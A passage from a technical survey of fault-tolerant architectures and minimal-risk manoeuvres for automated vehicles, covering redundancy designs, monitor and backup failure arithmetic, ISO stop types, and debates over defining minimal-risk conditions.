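In the van example, the primary loses its forward sensing and keeps planning to drive down the street at 50 km/h. The monitoring subsystem has its own model of the surroundings, which includes the van, so it rejects this plan and approves the fallback's plan to brake. The decision subsystem then passes on the fallback's commands. The fallback was already running, so the car doesn't have to wait for it to start.

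A broken primary might send a safe plan to the monitoring subsystem and a dangerous one to the decision subsystem. Comparing the copy that the decision subsystem returns with the plan sent to the monitoring subsystem reveals the difference.

If the fallback fails while the primary still works, the primary stops the car because it no longer has a backup. If the primary and fallback plans are both unacceptable, or the monitoring subsystem stops sending signals, the car carries out a manoeuvre it prepared before the failure, such as braking steadily to a halt.

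The primary, monitoring and fallback subsystems are each a "fault-containment unit": engineers treat the whole unit as faulty if any part fails, and assume that a faulty unit may send any message. The decision subsystem consists of two identical units, each simple enough that engineers can design it to go silent when it fails. TrustMotion reports that TTTech checked the design with software that explores every failure scenario in a model, and found it safe. That result depends on the real hardware failing only in the ways the model allows.

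### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

Engineers often use terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" to describe how a system behaves after a failure, but many publications don't define them. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines them by whether the system stays safe, whether it still performs its function, and how well it does so.

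| Regime | After the fault | Steering example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | The system performs its function at no less than nominal performance and stays safe | One of two motors fails, and the other can still steer as far and as fast as required |
| Fail-degraded | The system performs its function below nominal performance and stays safe | The remaining motor steers more slowly, and the car reduces its speed to match |
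| Fail-safe | The system stops performing its function and enters a defined condition that is safe | Power assistance switches off, and a driver steers by hand |
| Fail-unsafe | The system does not stay safe | Both motors fail in a curve |

The fail-safe example works only with a driver. In a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h, steering that switches itself off is fail-unsafe.

Whether a system is called fail-safe, fail-operational or fail-unsafe depends partly on which faults have occurred and which system the term describes. A steering motor that detects its own fault and switches off without obstructing a second motor is fail-safe. A steering system with two such motors can be fail-operational after one fault and fail-unsafe after two.

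By these definitions, a car whose backup can only pull over is not fail-operational, because it doesn't finish the trip. Its driving is fail-degraded until it stops. TrustMotion uses "fail-operational" more broadly, for a car that keeps operating safely when a part fails. A car that its manufacturer calls fail-operational may therefore be unable to finish its trip after a failure.

### Doers, checkers and voters

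Kopetz's design combines several older ideas about redundancy. In a university lecture, *Safety Architecture & Redundancy Patterns*, Koopman (2025) distinguishes redundancy for detecting faults, for keeping a function available, and for isolating safety-critical functions from the rest. As with two perception modules, comparing two computers doesn't show which one is wrong, so both have to stop producing output if they disagree. A second pair can then take over, an arrangement known as "dual 2-of-2".

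Two computers can instead work in parallel, with either able to continue alone. The vehicle can then keep driving if one computer stops responding, but not necessarily if one sends wrong commands. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) conclude in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* that designers have to balance reliability against self-diagnosis, which parallel systems without majority voting do not provide.

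In a doer/checker design, a complex "doer" plans the driving and a simpler "checker" can veto its plans. This lets engineers concentrate their strictest safety work on the checker. Kopetz's design has two doers, the primary and the fallback, and one checker for both.

Koopman et al. suggest testing a doer/checker design by imagining that the doer knows every detail of the design and tries to cause as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, the doer is safety-relevant too and needs the same strict development as the checker. For example, a design in which the checker gets its list of obstacles from the doer fails this test, because the doer could leave out a pedestrian.

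A monitor also detects only the problems it has rules for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated 108 drives with faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. They tested a "Simplex" monitor, which hands control to a simpler, verified controller when it detects a driving danger such as an imminent collision. The monitor detected none of the faulty commands, because they did not necessarily make the driving itself dangerous.

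Tsai and Hariri's own monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip within the rules. It detected 59 per cent of the faults and raised the share of successful trips from 44 to 73 per cent. A monitor that checked only whether the car was currently following the same rules detected 41 per cent but did not raise the success rate, often because it intervened too late. For a driverless car, a restricted area could be a street outside its ODD, so this check can also matter for safety.

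In voting designs, three channels each perform the whole driving task, and a simple voter follows any two that agree, with no separate checker. The channels use different software, so one programming error is less likely to affect them all. But different software can produce different plans even when nothing is wrong. One channel may plan to pass a parked lorry, another to wait behind it and the third to change lanes. All three plans may be safe, but no two agree, so the car carries out its stored stopping manoeuvre.

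### Four designs compared

Drago and colleagues compared Kopetz's design with three alternatives for a level 4 car on a motorway. The first uses three voting channels. The second, a "layered" design, gives the main and backup systems a checker each. In the third, AD-EYE, a supervisor sets limits on the main channel and switches to a backup if the channel exceeds them.

They assumed each complex part failed once in 100,000 hours and each simple part once in a million hours. In the baseline, one in eight failures of complex parts had a common cause. A failed complex part sent wrong output 30 per cent of the time and otherwise sent no output. The stored stop succeeded 85 per cent of the time.

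| Design | Response to the first failure of a complex part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Three voting channels | Usually continues with the other two | Operates longest if the channels seldom disagree |
| Layered | Stops if the main layer fails, continues if the backup layer fails | Safest over the 35,000 hours studied |
| Kopetz | Stops | Second safest over that period, but operates for less time |
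| AD-EYE | Usually stops | Most likely to end in a safe stop in the very long run |

No design was best on every measure. The layered and voting designs keep driving after some failures, so they operate longer but also spend more time without full protection. In the very long run, they were more likely than Kopetz's design to end in an unsafe state. Voting also did badly when healthy channels failed to reach a majority once in 10,000 hours, because each disagreement triggered a stored stopping manoeuvre that might fail.

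Drago and colleagues obtained these results from a model and did not check them against real vehicles. The model's inputs are preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, and it includes no repairs. Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, part of the group that promotes Kopetz's design.

### Common causes and hidden faults

The case for a backup usually starts with a calculation. Suppose the main and backup channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, and a fallback lasts 10 seconds, or 1/360 of an hour. If failures are independent, the rate at which the main channel fails and the backup then fails during the fallback is

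λ × λT = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 1/360 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour,

where λ is the failure rate of one channel and T the length of the fallback. This is about 3 in 100 billion. TrustMotion suggests that a level 4 system should fail no more than about once in 100 million hours, and on this calculation two quite ordinary channels would do about 360 times better.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the main channel's failures also disable the backup. The cause might be a shared power supply, a software error in both channels or water in a common connector. Writing β for this share, the rate is

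βλ = 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or 1 in a million, which is 100 times worse than TrustMotion's target. Making the fallback shorter does not help, because both channels fail at once.

The backup may also have failed earlier without any sign. If a workshop tests it every 1,000 hours and nothing else would reveal a fault, a fault stays hidden for 500 hours on average. With τ for the time between tests, the rate is

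λ × λτ/2 = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or 5 in a million. The table applies these rates to a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

| Assumption | Rate of losing both channels | In the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no hidden faults | 3 in 100 billion per hour | Once in about 10,000 years |
| 1% of failures have a common cause | 1 in a million per hour | About 4 times a year |
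| Backup faults stay hidden for up to 1,000 hours | 5 in a million per hour | About 18 times a year |

The backup therefore has to be observable too. To reach TrustMotion's target in the hidden-fault case, the car would have to either test its backup every two hours or run a continuous self-test that detects 99.8 per cent of backup faults immediately, leaving the rest to be found in the workshop. In the common-cause case, the shared failures would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

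Kopetz's design makes part of the backup observable, since the monitoring subsystem checks the fallback's plans even when the car isn't following them. Checking plans doesn't test a backup brake pump or steering motor that stays idle until needed. The car can test these only by using them, for instance by braking with the backup pump at the start of each trip.

A hidden fault can improve a reliability figure. The AD-EYE design has no check on whether the backup's plans are correct. When Drago and colleagues increased the share of failures that produce wrong output, the modelled car operated for longer on average, partly because it kept driving with a defective backup that it had not detected.

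It is harder to show that a backup is independent of the main system than to show that it works. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, reports that an industry working group on safe architectures sees making subsystems sufficiently independent in real hardware and software as a key challenge. The group is still examining how a manufacturer could argue that it has done this. A figure such as 1 per cent is therefore hard to justify in advance, although the result depends directly on it.

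In the comparison of four designs, changing the share of failures due to common causes affected how soon cars failed but hardly changed the proportion that ended safely. Other events, such as a failed stored stop, probably account for most of the unsafe endings. Common causes could still matter for a maintained fleet, because the model runs every car without repairs until it stops for good.

### Monitoring the monitor and switching by mistake

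A monitor can also fail, and so can a second monitor added to check it. Kopetz's design ends this chain with a decision subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The monitoring subsystem is too complex to be perfect, but its errors usually cause harm only in combination with another failure. If it wrongly approves a plan, the plan is dangerous only if the channel that produced it is also faulty. If it wrongly rejects the primary channel, the fallback takes over.

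A faulty monitor that approves every plan looks the same from outside as a working monitor that has had no dangerous plans to reject. This fault can stay hidden just as a backup's can, so the same arithmetic applies. The car could test for it by occasionally sending the monitor a deliberately dangerous plan and checking that the monitor rejects it, while keeping the plan from reaching the brakes or steering.

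If the monitor goes silent, the modelled version of Kopetz's design carries out the stored stop. Under Drago and colleagues' assumptions, the monitor goes silent about 7 times in a million hours, and 15 per cent of stored stops fail. The monitor alone would therefore lead to an unsafe state about once in a million hours, again 100 times TrustMotion's target. This result depends heavily on the 15 per cent failure rate, which is an estimate. Drago and colleagues also assume that simple parts can only go silent, but acknowledge that real ones might fail in other ways.

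Switching to the backup on a false alarm can make things worse even if the switch works correctly, because the backup is often less capable than the main system. In AD-EYE, for example, the backup uses simplified perception and a set of paths that engineers have validated in advance.

Suppose that one in 1,000 stops made by the backup ends in a collision. If the main channel fails once in 10,000 hours, stops after real failures cause one collision in 10 million hours. If the monitor also wrongly rejects a healthy main channel once in 1,000 hours, those needless switches cause one collision in a million hours, ten times as many. Improving the backup reduces both kinds of collision, while a more accurate monitor reduces only those caused by needless switches.

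### Switching responsibility in the dependability cage

Some designs transfer responsibility to a person after the car has stopped. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method for a delivery van. The van carries monitoring software called a "dependability cage", and a remote safety operator watches live data from the van. The method belongs to the same line of work as the two-network monitor tested on a Volkswagen ID.3.

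The van has four driving modes:

| Mode | Who drives | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | ADS | ADS |
| Limited autonomous driving | ADS, with a smaller safety distance | ADS and operator |
| Remote manual driving | Operator | Operator |
| Emergency stop | The van brakes automatically and stays stopped | Operator |

The cage requests an emergency stop if the lidar detects an obstacle in a zone around the van's path, or if the camera image is not sharp enough. Only the operator can then return the van to autonomous driving. If a dustbin narrows the road, for example, the operator can select limited autonomous driving, and the van tries to pass with a smaller safety distance. Requiring the operator's approval prevents the van from repeatedly stopping and restarting as a faulty measurement comes and goes.

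Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote the rules for changing modes as a state machine, which software can check exhaustively. In their safety argument, they assume negligible delays between the sensors and the rest of the ADS, and between the van and the control centre. Delays matter on the road because at 20 metres per second, the highest speed in their tests, the van travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second.

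The team first tested the method with a one-eighth-scale car on an indoor track, simulating a delivery round. They then drove a full-size electric van towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 metres per second. The cage detected the object and requested an emergency stop 1 metre before impact. If the 1 metre figure is literal, the request came too late, because braking at 8 m/s² takes about 1.6 metres even from 5 metres per second. In another test, the cage detected a translucent bag over the camera and requested a stop.

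The evaluation was qualitative, with no rates for missed obstacles, false alarms or failed transfers. It showed that the van and the operator can exchange responsibility in staged situations, but it did not test a handover to a second driving computer. The architecture would allow a redundant module to replace a failed one. The van's automatic response is currently to stop, but Aniculaesei and colleagues plan to add responses that keep it driving. If the cage or the brakes fail, an operator who depends on a mobile connection can't reliably replace them in time.

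### What operators duplicate and what it costs

Operators use separate backup hardware. Waymo's 2021 safety report describes a second computer that runs continuously in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. It also describes a secondary braking system, a redundant steering motor system with independent controllers and separate power supplies, and independent power sources for critical driving systems. Volvo lists duplicate steering, braking, computing, communication and power systems for the lorry it builds for Aurora's driving system.

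These descriptions cover the parts a level 4 fallback needs, but calculating how well the vehicle is protected also requires the share of common-cause failures and the time it takes to detect a dead backup.

Duplicate parts add cost and weight, and they also increase the number of failures. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and a car must stop whenever either of its two channels fails, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, will average two such stops a day. With one channel per car, the fleet would average only one failure a day, but the affected car would have no backup.

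*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) proposes a way to determine how much redundancy a particular ODD requires. For each fault and driving condition, engineers specify whether the car must still be able to keep driving with reduced performance or only complete an MRM. Software then rejects any design that doesn't meet these requirements and compares the rest on cost.

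The proposal applies this method to a hypothetical car with eight sensors, two computers, two networks, two power supplies and four steering and braking units. The design failed at first because some sensor faults left too little coverage in certain directions. Coverage was worst for measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The same hardware passed once camera, lidar and radar failures each triggered a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) instead of continued driving.

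Even then, the rear camera was the only part the designers could remove. They had to keep both computers, both networks, both power supplies and all the steering and braking units. They had more options when changing the sensors. The cheapest design moved part of the rear lidar's work to the front lidar and reduced lifetime costs by 5.55 per cent. It remained cheaper than the original under all 5,000 combinations of cost assumptions tested.

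The sensor abilities, safety thresholds and costs are all invented, so the result does not show that a real car could do without its rear camera or lidar. The cheapest design also requires an MRM after four of the five kinds of sensor fault, whereas the original policy let the car continue. The cost model leaves out the resulting interrupted trips, towing and time out of service, which could cost more than the 5.55 per cent saving.

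## Choosing and carrying out a minimal-risk manoeuvre

Once a working system has control of the damaged car, it has to choose where to stop. A motorway shoulder is usually a better place than a traffic lane, but reaching it takes more sensing, steering and time. A car that has lost much of its sensing may only be able to brake to a stop in its lane, which leaves it standing in traffic.

The choice also depends on the vehicle and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in its vocabulary of automated driving, contrasts a car on a motorway that has a minor sensor fault with a slow urban shuttle whose forward lidar is damaged. The car might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, while the shuttle might stop immediately. At low speed the shuttle needs only a few metres to stop, and driving further would take it through space it can't sense.

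### Types of manoeuvre

ISO 23793-1, the standard for MRMs, defines three types of manoeuvre and distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. The table also includes continuing at low speed, which is not an ISO type.

| Manoeuvre | What the car does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, straight stop | Brakes without steering | Brakes, and a road that stays straight until the car stops |
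| Type 2, in-lane stop | Brakes and steers to stay in its lane | Brakes, steering and knowledge of the lane's course |
| Type 3, road-shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lanes and stops on the shoulder | Everything for type 2, plus a view of the lanes it crosses and of the shoulder |
| Driving on slowly | Continues to a better stopping place | Propulsion, steering, brakes and enough forward view for the reduced speed |

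The 2024 standard sets minimum requirements and tests only for types 1 and 2. ISO registered a second part on the shoulder stop as a project in August 2024. Kröger and Brettin (2026) still cite it as a draft in *Automated vehicles*. An early proposal to ISO had five types, including stops in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane. The shoulder stop was type 4 in that proposal, so the type numbers in older papers can be misleading.

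A straight stop can take a car out of its lane, even on a gentle curve. If the front wheels point straight ahead while the car brakes over a distance s on a curve of radius R, it stops about s²/(2R) to one side of its path along the lane. Braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 24 metres, so on a curve with a radius of 200 metres the car stops 1.4 metres to one side, enough to cross the line in an ordinary lane. From 100 km/h, braking at the same rate takes 96 metres. On a gentle motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car then stops 4.7 metres to one side, which is more than a lane's width.

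In ISO's state diagram, an active ADS is either in normal operation or carrying out an MRM. The other states are the MRC, sustained standstill and manual driving. The ADS starts an MRM only when it can't continue the driving task. The MRM leads to the MRC, where standstill management keeps the vehicle stationary. A person may take over during the manoeuvre, but a car with nobody at the wheel can't rely on that.

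Once an MRM has started, the ADS can't return to normal operation by itself, and Kröger and Brettin note that moving off again always requires human interaction. A false alarm that triggers an MRM therefore halts the trip until someone intervenes, while one that only slows the car has an effect that is easy to reverse. Pausing because of a change in the weather does not count as an MRM if the car is still within its ODD, so the car can drive on by itself afterwards.

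ISO requires the ADS to choose a type of MRM according to the vehicle's condition and the traffic. The aim is the safest achievable stop rather than a sudden emergency stop, and the manoeuvre may break a traffic rule, for instance by stopping in a lane. A separate collision-avoidance function runs in parallel and can still brake harder if an obstacle appears.

According to *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University in Japan, the standard ranks a shoulder stop above an in-lane stop and generally avoids switching to a more complex type of manoeuvre. A car heading for the shoulder can switch to an in-lane stop if it loses its side view, and to a straight stop if it then loses its steering. A car that has begun an in-lane stop would generally finish it, even if a shoulder appears 50 metres further on. This keeps a damaged car from attempting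 more than it can do, but makes the first choice important.

If the backup power fails too, only the failure mitigation strategy described earlier remains. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) prefers stopping the car this way to letting it coast to a halt, because a coasting car might hit something.

### What a sensor failure rules out

The Keio team worked out which failures affect which manoeuvres on a motorway. Their model car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. To carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, it needs information on the vehicles around it, the lane markings and the shoulder. A failure that hides the adjacent lane makes a lane change risky, but the car can still stay in its lane. Without the front camera, the car can't detect lane markings, so steering within the lane also becomes risky. Losing the view ahead or behind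 affects how the car should brake.

Where a failed sensor might be missing a hazard, the strategy adds a virtual object to the risk assessment. It then chooses a manoeuvre using the time headway (the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed of the one behind) and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed).

Suppose a car's sensors can detect vehicles only 30 metres back along the lane between it and the shoulder. Its software models a virtual vehicle just beyond that range, travelling 10 metres per second faster than the car. The time to collision is 3 seconds, so a lane change that takes 4 seconds is too dangerous. Braking first would increase the danger by raising the closing speed.

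The strategy reduced collision risk in three simulated motorway scenarios, each with several failed sensors. These tests can show that the method is feasible, but not how often it would choose a poor manoeuvre. The team also defined a failure as a complete loss of data. A camera that still delivers plausible but wrong lane markings would not create a virtual object, because the car would not register the camera as failed.

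### Stopping within the road last seen to be clear

A car that loses its forward view has to stop within the stretch of road it last saw to be clear. As in the earlier stopping condition, the distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

The table uses the values from the van example, t = 0.5 seconds and a = 4 m/s².

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
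| 20 km/h | 3 m | 4 m | 7 m | 1.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 24 m | 31 m | 4.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 14 m | 96 m | 110 m | 7.4 s |
| 130 km/h | 18 m | 163 m | 181 m | 9.5 s |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 km/h quadruples the braking distance, and the total stopping distance grows from 31 to 110 metres. If the car's sensors last detected 100 metres of clear road, the car can stop well within that distance from 50 km/h, but from 100 km/h it will still be travelling at 33 km/h when it reaches the end.

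The clear stretch is often much shorter than the sensors' range because there is another vehicle in front. It helps that this vehicle is moving, but it may brake hard just after the car's sensors fail. If it brakes at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h, it stops in 48 metres. The car behind needs 110 metres, so it must be at least 62 metres back when its sensors fail to avoid a collision. A common rule of thumb in Germany, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives only 50 metres, and the car would then hit the stationary vehicle at about 35 km/h. A driverless car that relies on this kind of stop therefore has to keep a longer distance than many human drivers do, throughout every trip.

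Harder braking shortens the stopping distance but increases the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², the following driver needs a gap of 13 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 fewer metres, so the gap must be 12 metres longer, or 25 metres in total.

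### Keeping a stop ready at every moment

A car can avoid having to plan a stop with failed sensors by planning it beforehand. It repeats the following cycle, perhaps ten times a second:

1. Plan the next stretch of normal driving, and a stop that branches off from the end of it.
2. Check that the tyres have enough grip for the stop and that it avoids every place where another road user might be.
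3. If the stop passes, store it and drive the next stretch. If it fails, carry out the last stored stop.

The car moves on only after it has found a new stop that passes, so it always has one in reserve. The emergency stop that Duerr and colleagues designed for "blind" execution works on a similar principle. In another version, described in the Keio study, Svensson and others treated the safe stop as an optimal control problem and proposed a library of trajectories supported by a safety monitor.

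If a monitor takes up to 0.3 seconds to detect bad sensor data, every plan made in that time may be based on bad data. A car that plans ten times a second therefore has to store at least its last four planned stops and use the oldest when the monitor detects bad data. By then the car has driven past the point where it calculated that stop, so each planned stop has to begin with a period of normal driving. If that period lasts 0.5 seconds, the stored stop from 50 km/h consists of 7 metres of normal driving and 24 metres of braking, the same 31 metres as before.

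A stored stop is also reliable only if the brakes and steering still work as they did when the car planned it. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* criticises earlier planning methods, including the one by Svensson and others, for not considering faults that change how the vehicle handles. If a failed brake circuit halves the deceleration, the car overshoots its planned stopping point by 24 metres. To cover this case, the car would have to store a second stop for the weaker brakes and drive slowly enough for that stop to pass the same check.

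The most difficult assumptions are about other people. In the 4 seconds it takes to stop from 50 km/h, a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second covers 8 metres. If the planner allows for pedestrians walking in any direction, someone on the pavement up to 8 metres from the car's path may make a stop fail the check. The car could then hardly ever drive at 50 km/h in a city. At 20 km/h, the stop takes 1.9 seconds and the distance falls to 4 metres, but most people on the pavement are still that close to the car's path.

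A planner for city streets therefore has to assume that other people behave more or less normally. It assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement, oncoming cars keep to their side and the driver behind leaves enough room. The stored stop is safe only while these assumptions hold, and they fail if a child runs into the road after a ball. The "eyes-closed" method of Laine and colleagues avoids such assumptions, but is hard to apply to a busy street.

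### When to brake and when to steer

A car on its way to the shoulder can brake immediately or only after it has left its lane. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation* compares the two options in a simulation of three automated vehicles following one another on a straight road. The middle vehicle has a severe fault and has to park on the shoulder.

| Start of braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Time for the rear vehicle to close the gap |
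|---|---|---|---|
| At once, still in the lane | 8.2 s | 118 m | 13.9 s |
| After leaving the lane | 10.8 s | 191 m | 7.6 s |

The vehicle that brakes late travels 73 metres further and takes 2.6 seconds longer, which works out at 100 km/h over the extra distance. In effect, it continues at full speed until it has left the lane, then makes the same stop. The rear vehicle slows down less and catches up with the leading one sooner. Late braking also puts less sideways load on the faulty vehicle, and the study recommends it where the surroundings allow.

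That recommendation makes sense if the fault is in the steering or drive and the sensors are working. If the car is losing its view ahead, travelling another 73 metres at 100 km/h could be more dangerous than disturbing the traffic behind it. When to brake therefore depends on the fault and on whether there is enough shoulder to stop on.

In the study's simulation of halved steering output, when the controller's model included the fault, the resulting lateral position error was less than 0.013 millimetres. No real car follows a path that closely, but the simulated vehicle obeyed almost the same equations as the controller's model, the fault's size was known and constant, and no traffic interfered. The comparison of braking times is more informative because it depends mainly on speed and distance.

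Steering may also help when an obstacle is too close for the car to brake in time. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 1,880 emergencies at a T-junction, varying the speed, time to collision and grip. The software searched for an escape path by growing a tree of random branches from the car's position. Strategies that included steering avoided a collision in 81 per cent of cases. Their mean impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone.

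Arab and colleagues call this an "evasive minimum risk maneuver", though it is closer to what ISO classes as collision avoidance. They assume that the car can recognise the hazards around it. The 81 per cent figure is therefore unreliable for a car that has lost its side view, because the car may swerve into someone it hasn't detected. The figures also cover only one junction, where stopping and steering clear were about equally difficult.

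### Driving on to a better place

Postponing the stop may be safer if the car still has enough working parts. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on automated driving, notes that a system with reduced functionality may need limits on its behaviour and how long it continues. Suppose a car has lost one of two driving channels, and the other fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance of losing the second channel during a ten-minute drive to a car park is about 1 in 60,000. That may be much lower than the risk of stopping in a busy lane, unless whatever disabled the first channel is about to disable the second.

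*A Fail-Operational Control Architecture Approach and Dead-Reckoning Strategy* describes a case study with an automated bus at the port of Málaga, on a route with roundabouts, merging streets and junctions. The bus's satellite positioning deteriorates and then fails completely. Engineers have marked where the bus may and may not stop, so that it doesn't halt wherever the failure occurs. The bus uses dead reckoning to reach a permitted stop, working out its position by adding up its own movements. A small heading error puts a vehicle further off course the further it drives, so permitted stops have to be close together unless the bus can also correct its position from landmarks or lane markings.

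The car must also be able to move safely. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over.

A simple calculation shows when a more difficult manoeuvre is worthwhile. Let m be the probability of a collision during the manoeuvre, h the probability per minute that another vehicle hits the stationary car, and T the number of minutes until someone moves it. For small probabilities, the total risk is about

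R = m + hT.

The figures below are invented.

| Stop | m | h | R after 2 minutes | R after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 3.05% |
| On the shoulder | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.53% |

In this example, reaching the shoulder is ten times as dangerous as braking in the lane, but it is still safer overall if the car will stay stopped for more than about four and a half minutes. The ADS can't determine this time, T, from its sensors, because it depends on how quickly the operator's staff respond and whether the fault can clear by itself. An ADS that minimises only m, the risk of the manoeuvre itself, would always choose the lane stop here, even when that makes the total risk nearly six times as high.

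### Minimal risk and acceptable risk

Nolte and colleagues found that stopping suited every scenario for their unmanned vehicle, which protects road workers, because it drives slowly and stays within a limited area. They add that a safe state is hard to define for automated vehicles with a wider range of functions.

The term "minimal-risk condition" hides this difficulty because "minimal" only means less risky than whatever else the vehicle could have done at that moment. A bad option therefore still counts as minimal-risk if all the others are worse.

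SAE International lets the nature of a minimal risk condition (MRC) vary with the extent of the system's failure. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who wrote the Stanford Center for Internet and Society post about the deer strike, argues that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. If an MRC is the best state an automated driving system (ADS) can reach, every ADS that manages to stop has reached one. A level 3 system that stops in its lane whenever the person fails to respond would then be level 4, and level 3 would no longer exist.

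Walker Smith proposes two terms instead. The "attainable" MRC is the state the ADS can reach with its remaining abilities. The "expected" MRC is the state it should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings but ignoring the ADS's own limits. The expected MRC is outside any active traffic lane unless the vehicle or the road makes that impossible.

A broken driveshaft in heavy traffic may make the shoulder physically unreachable, so stopping in the lane can be both the attainable and the expected minimal risk condition (MRC). After the deer strike, the car could not reach the shoulder only because it had lost sensors. Stopping in the lane was then the attainable MRC but not the expected one, so the automated driving system (ADS) had failed. The lack of a backup power supply would not lower the expectation either. Walker Smith doesn't think every such failure deserves blame,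 but wants people to recognise each one as a failure.

He concedes that it is hard to draw a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator might belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed for automated driving from the start. If a failed actuator prevents the car from reaching the shoulder, its stop could count as a success or a failure depending on where the manufacturer draws the line.

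The fault-tolerance taxonomy introduced earlier sets a different standard, defining a safe state as one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", as quoted by Brettin and colleagues. An MRC may exceed the accepted risk, in which case it is not a safe state. They also argue that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed an MRM, even if it happens to reach an MRC.

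The expected MRC and the safe state can give opposite answers:

| Situation | Expected MRC | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on a wide, empty shoulder | Yes | Usually |
| Driveshaft breaks, stop in a motorway lane | Yes | Probably not |
| ADS loses its side view, stop in a motorway lane | No | Probably not |
| ADS loses its side view, stop in a quiet 20 km/h street | No | Possibly |

Walker Smith's test shows whether the ADS did what a working one should have done, which is useful for assigning a level or investigating an incident. It is less useful for judging the danger to other road users, because a stationary car is equally dangerous to someone approaching at 100 km/h whether it stopped because of a broken driveshaft or a failed sensor. The safe state is the better standard for deciding whether a vehicle may drive somewhere at all, because it depends on the danger itself. But it requires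 a threshold for unreasonable risk, and Kröger and Brettin point out that people understand terms such as "risk" and "safety" differently.

Whether the threshold applies to each stop or to the whole fleet also matters. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work on judging an MRC by how often MRMs occur, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. In the invented example above, a 30-minute lane stop has a 3 per cent chance of ending in a collision. If each car makes such a stop once in 10,000 hours, the fleet has about 3 such collisions per million hours of driving. If each car makes one every 100 hours, the fleet has about 300. A manufacturer could argue that the lower rate is acceptable for the fleet, although few people would call any one of those stops safe.

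Brettin and colleagues require the overall system to be safe even when it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A fleet-wide average can support a claim of safety only if dangerous stops are rare and the manufacturer has no reasonable way to prevent them. Otherwise, thousands of uneventful hours on quiet streets could offset a predictable danger at one particular place.

### Tunnels, level crossings and fast lanes

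In some places, stopping in lane is so dangerous that the car needs a different manoeuvre. Suppose a car loses its long-range sensors 200 metres before the end of a tunnel with no shoulder, but can still detect obstacles up to 10 metres ahead. At 25 km/h, it can stop within that distance and will leave the tunnel in 29 seconds. Another vehicle may still hit it from behind, but the closing speed would be lower than if the car had stopped, and the risk would last half a minute rather than until someone arrived to move it. If the exit were 5 kilometres away, driving out at that speed would take 12 minutes, and an emergency bay would be a better destination. The car would have to find the bay without satellite positioning, which is unreliable in tunnels.

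A car that has come to a stable stop on a level crossing may still be in the path of a train. Suppose the danger zone around the tracks is 10 metres long and the car is 5 metres long. At 50 km/h, the standard 31-metre stop leaves the car at least partly in the zone if the fault occurs when its front is between 16 and 31 metres from the zone. The car covers that stretch in about 1.1 seconds, so a fault is unlikely to occur there on any one crossing, but in a large fleet it eventually will.

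Braking harder, at 8 m/s², stops the car in 19 metres, which is short enough if the fault occurs at least 19 metres before the zone. If it occurs in the last 3 metres of the critical stretch, the car has to keep going. Braking at only 2 m/s², the car needs 55 metres and stops well beyond the tracks, provided the road on the far side is clear. The car should therefore not enter the crossing until there is room for it on the far side, and the planner should reject any stored stop that ends on the tracks. Both rules require the car to have the crossing's location before anything fails.

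On a three-lane motorway with traffic driving on the right, a car in the left lane has to cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. If it has lost its view to the right, it can't tell whether those lanes are clear. Suppose each lane carries 1,200 randomly spaced vehicles an hour at 100 km/h, or one every 83 metres on average, and a lane change needs 30 metres of free space. The chance that the space is occupied is then about 30 per cent for one lane and 51 per cent for at least one of the two. Some of the other drivers would brake or swerve in time, but an MRM can't be designed to depend on that.

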